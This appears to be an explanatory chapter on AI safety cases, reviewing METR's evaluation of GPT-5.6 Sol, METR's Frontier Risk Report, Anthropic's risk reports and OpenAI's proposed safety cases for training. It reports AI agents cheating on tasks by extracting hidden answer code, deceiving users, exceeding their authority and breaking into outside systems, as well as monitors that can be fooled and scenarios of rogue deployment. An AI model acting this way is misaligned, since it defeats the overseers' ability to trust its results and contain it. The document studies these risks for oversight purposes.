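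Sometimes a single test produces conflicting results. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of the software tasks it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts.

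| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. Averaging them would not help, because they measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does the work as set, while counting it as success also includes the model's skill at getting round the rules. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so the estimate that excludes them is the least certain.

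An assessor should keep all three results and check whether they lead to the same decision. If the threshold were, hypothetically, 100 hours, the model would stay below it under METR's standard method, even at the upper end of the interval. The model would cross the threshold if cheating counted as success, and the result would be unclear if METR discarded the cheating attempts. A company that reported only 11.3 hours would hide that the outcome depended on its scoring rule.

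The right scoring rule also depends on the risk. A faked result should count for little in a claim about AI research. In the network-attack case, the ability to extract hidden code is close to what an attacker wants, so the cheating should count as evidence of a dangerous skill.

METR based its verdict on other evidence, namely benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research. METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on how METR scored its own tasks. But the benchmark scores came from the model's developer, and past trends don't reliably predict sudden jumps. The evidence is probably enough to rule out full automation, but not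 to decide a close case.

METR also found the model's misconduct somewhat reassuring. The misconduct was fairly obvious, and OpenAI detected it and told METR, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice something worse too. METR also warned that much better behaviour in future models could be more concerning, because they might have learned to evade the monitors. This is reasonable, but it means a safety case can't use the model's behaviour alone to show that the monitoring works, since either good or bad behaviour could be reassuring or worrying. METR says that assessing the monitoring requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

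A safety case should state the terms under which an evaluation was done alongside its result. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about its evaluation. METR says the informal understanding was that the teams would check only for confidential material, and that METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

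### Evidence from inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* combines more kinds of evidence than a test of one model can. METR says in its progress report that it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. It examined whether the AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment.

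| Question | Main evidence | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agents have the means? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and company accounts of how staff used agents | They completed software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was cheap to check, but were weaker at strategy and stealth |
| Did they have a motive? | Public and private incident reports, cheating in METR's own tasks, and the incentives in training | On hard tasks they routinely deceived users or exceeded their authority, but METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
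| Did they have the opportunity? | Information about architecture and monitoring, tests without written reasoning, and the attack on Anthropic's monitors | Real monitors caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and a skilled person could disable or fool them |

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

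This argument is strongest on opportunity, because its sources there have different weaknesses. METR used information about the models' architecture to establish that each company's most capable model could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. A model cannot change its architecture to mislead a tester, though it might change its behaviour. METR also gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, which may not reflect what agents do at work. But it relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look readable, so that part of the argument depends on the companies' honesty.

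The conclusion does not cover the wide range of cases between starting a small rogue deployment and hiding a large one. It also assumes that the company is already investigating, but an investigation could take months to start. Anthropic took about three months to discover that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A rogue deployment might do considerable damage in that time, even if it could not survive an investigation.

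METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. A company should therefore not treat the reassuring half of the conclusion, which describes February and March 2026, as evidence about its current models.

### When the conclusion is better than the argument

Anthropic's risk reports come closer to safety cases, because the company argues from evidence to a stated level of risk. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about sabotage into numbered claims. One covers what to expect based on earlier models and training incentives, and another covers the results of alignment tests. A reviewer can therefore challenge one claim without rejecting the whole report.

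The section on automated research had more serious problems. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low if Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automated research and development in any field. It based this conclusion partly on its survey of employees who used the model.

METR (2026) reviewed this section and found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed it. METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative, and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

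METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. But it agreed in the end because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model was incapable of research in key fields, and there were no public reports that the model had automated any of those fields.

Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but METR's agreement does not show that it was right to release the model, because Anthropic made that decision before the later evidence existed. The lack of public reports is also fairly weak evidence, since a company that automated part of its research might not disclose it. A reviewer should grade the argument and the conclusion separately, because a company that reuses a bad argument may be wrong the next time.

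METR also reviewed a revised draft and still found, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support the conclusion. Rewording alone could not fix this, because the survey was too small to be informative.

Anthropic's August report shows how quickly such an argument can go out of date. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says that the report covers events up to 15 July and that a month's gap had come to seem long. Anthropic disclosed its models' three break-ins later in July. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but had not, and thezvi recommends that it request one next time.

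### OpenAI's safety cases for training

METR and Anthropic mostly assessed models that already existed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed applying safety cases earlier, by requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier *reinforcement learning* run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

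The proposed case joins evidence about three technical safeguards:

- For alignment training, staff and AI agents look for flawed tasks that reward cheating. The company also tracks whether models recognise tests, and sets limits that would block further training.
- For containment, the company attacks its own test environments with versions of the model still in training, and stores the records of what agents do so that nobody can alter them.
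- For monitoring, the company aims to catch every known kind of misconduct. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, the model could learn to hide its intentions, and monitors would lose their best source of evidence. The rule therefore helps prevent one safeguard's failure from causing another's.

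OpenAI also wants someone to argue against the safety case. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, another employee writes a dissent report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior research and safety leaders and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is valid.

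The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI went further in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November. It said it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from internal use to customers. It also said frontier training should take place without live internet access.

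These are substantial changes, but OpenAI has not said how strong the evidence must be. OpenAI wrote in its November post that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions must go to either body. Outsiders could better judge the system if OpenAI published a safety case, with its dissent report, for a run it wanted to continue.

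### The problem of motivated argument

A safety case is an argument for a conclusion that its writers usually want to reach. They know the launch date and can keep adding evidence until the case looks convincing.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) thinks this problem is serious enough that safety cases should not set the speed of AI development. He criticises a system in which a company must persuade outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and stop development if it cannot. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let development continue. Companies would then carry on dangerously with the auditors' approval.

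He also objects that such a system would act too late. A company that waits until a dangerous model is nearly ready may be unable to stop in time, or someone may steal the model. And if deployment attracts scrutiny, companies may keep their best models private, which would leave the public less aware of what AI can do.

OpenAI's proposed remedies would partly help. A dissent report forces someone to look for flaws, and individual vetoes let the most worried reviewer block a decision without a majority. But the dissenter works for the same company, and an employee who saw OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers may hesitate to write a damaging report. Several vetoes also add little if everyone with a veto relies on the same summary from the training team, because they can all miss the same problem, just as several tests can.

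Outside reviewers address the conflict of interest more directly. METR's review of Anthropic's survey is good evidence that outside reviewers can expose a weak argument even when they agree with its conclusion. But neither review made Anthropic withdraw the model. A stronger arrangement would have outsiders write the opposing case, with access to the same records, and require the company to publish both cases. The company could also record its past safety cases and grade them against later incidents. If its claims of "very low risk" keep proving wrong, readers should give less weight to the next one.

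None of these remedies solves the deeper problem Westover raises, that the necessary science is missing. Long agrees that unsolved scientific questions make it unclear how to apply established safety engineering to advanced AI, or whether it would work. This objection is strongest against arguments that a capable model is trustworthy, and weaker against claims about limited abilities or particular safeguards, because evaluators can test those claims.

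Westover's preferred stopgaps depend less on judging each model. One would bar companies from using AI models for AI research until six months after making them. A fixed delay is much harder to argue around than a safety case, but it would apply equally to harmless and dangerous models, and someone would still have to choose its length. Westover wants governments to use risk assessment as part of a broader judgement. The sensible compromise is to use safety cases to expose weak evidence and stop particular releases, but not as the only safeguard. When the evidence is inconclusive, the company should have to wait, because otherwise gaps in the science would count in favour of release.

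### When to assess the model again

A safety case applies only while its assumptions hold. Long describes safety assurance as a process that runs from the start of development until the system is retired. The company should therefore write the triggers for a new assessment into the original case, before it has a reason to dismiss them.

| Trigger | What to reassess in the network-attack case | What to do meanwhile |
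|---|---|---|
| Further training improves the model | The 40% success rate at the middle step | Keep the earlier version in use |
| Customers can connect it to a new tool | The success rate and the safeguards | Limit the tool to test accounts |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak | The share of groups that get past the safeguards | Block it, or restrict access |
| Police or security firms report more attacks than expected | The number of groups and attempts | Tighten the monitoring |
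| The model attacks a system during a test | Containment, and every claim about the model's own conduct | Stop similar tests |
| Six months pass without any other trigger | The whole case | Let the approval expire unless someone renews it |

OpenAI has adopted some of these triggers. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company has committed, under EU rules, to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. Six months is a reasonable maximum interval, but it is too long to rely on alone when companies release new models within weeks of each other.

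Triggers also have to cover models that are never released to customers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally and only in some cases to internal use where a model might get around oversight. A trigger tied to a public launch would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's proposal for training is stricter. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately start its plan for pausing all affected runs. By the same logic, when an incident exposes a danger that a test should have caught, the company has to reopen every earlier verdict that relied on that test, including those on older models still in use.
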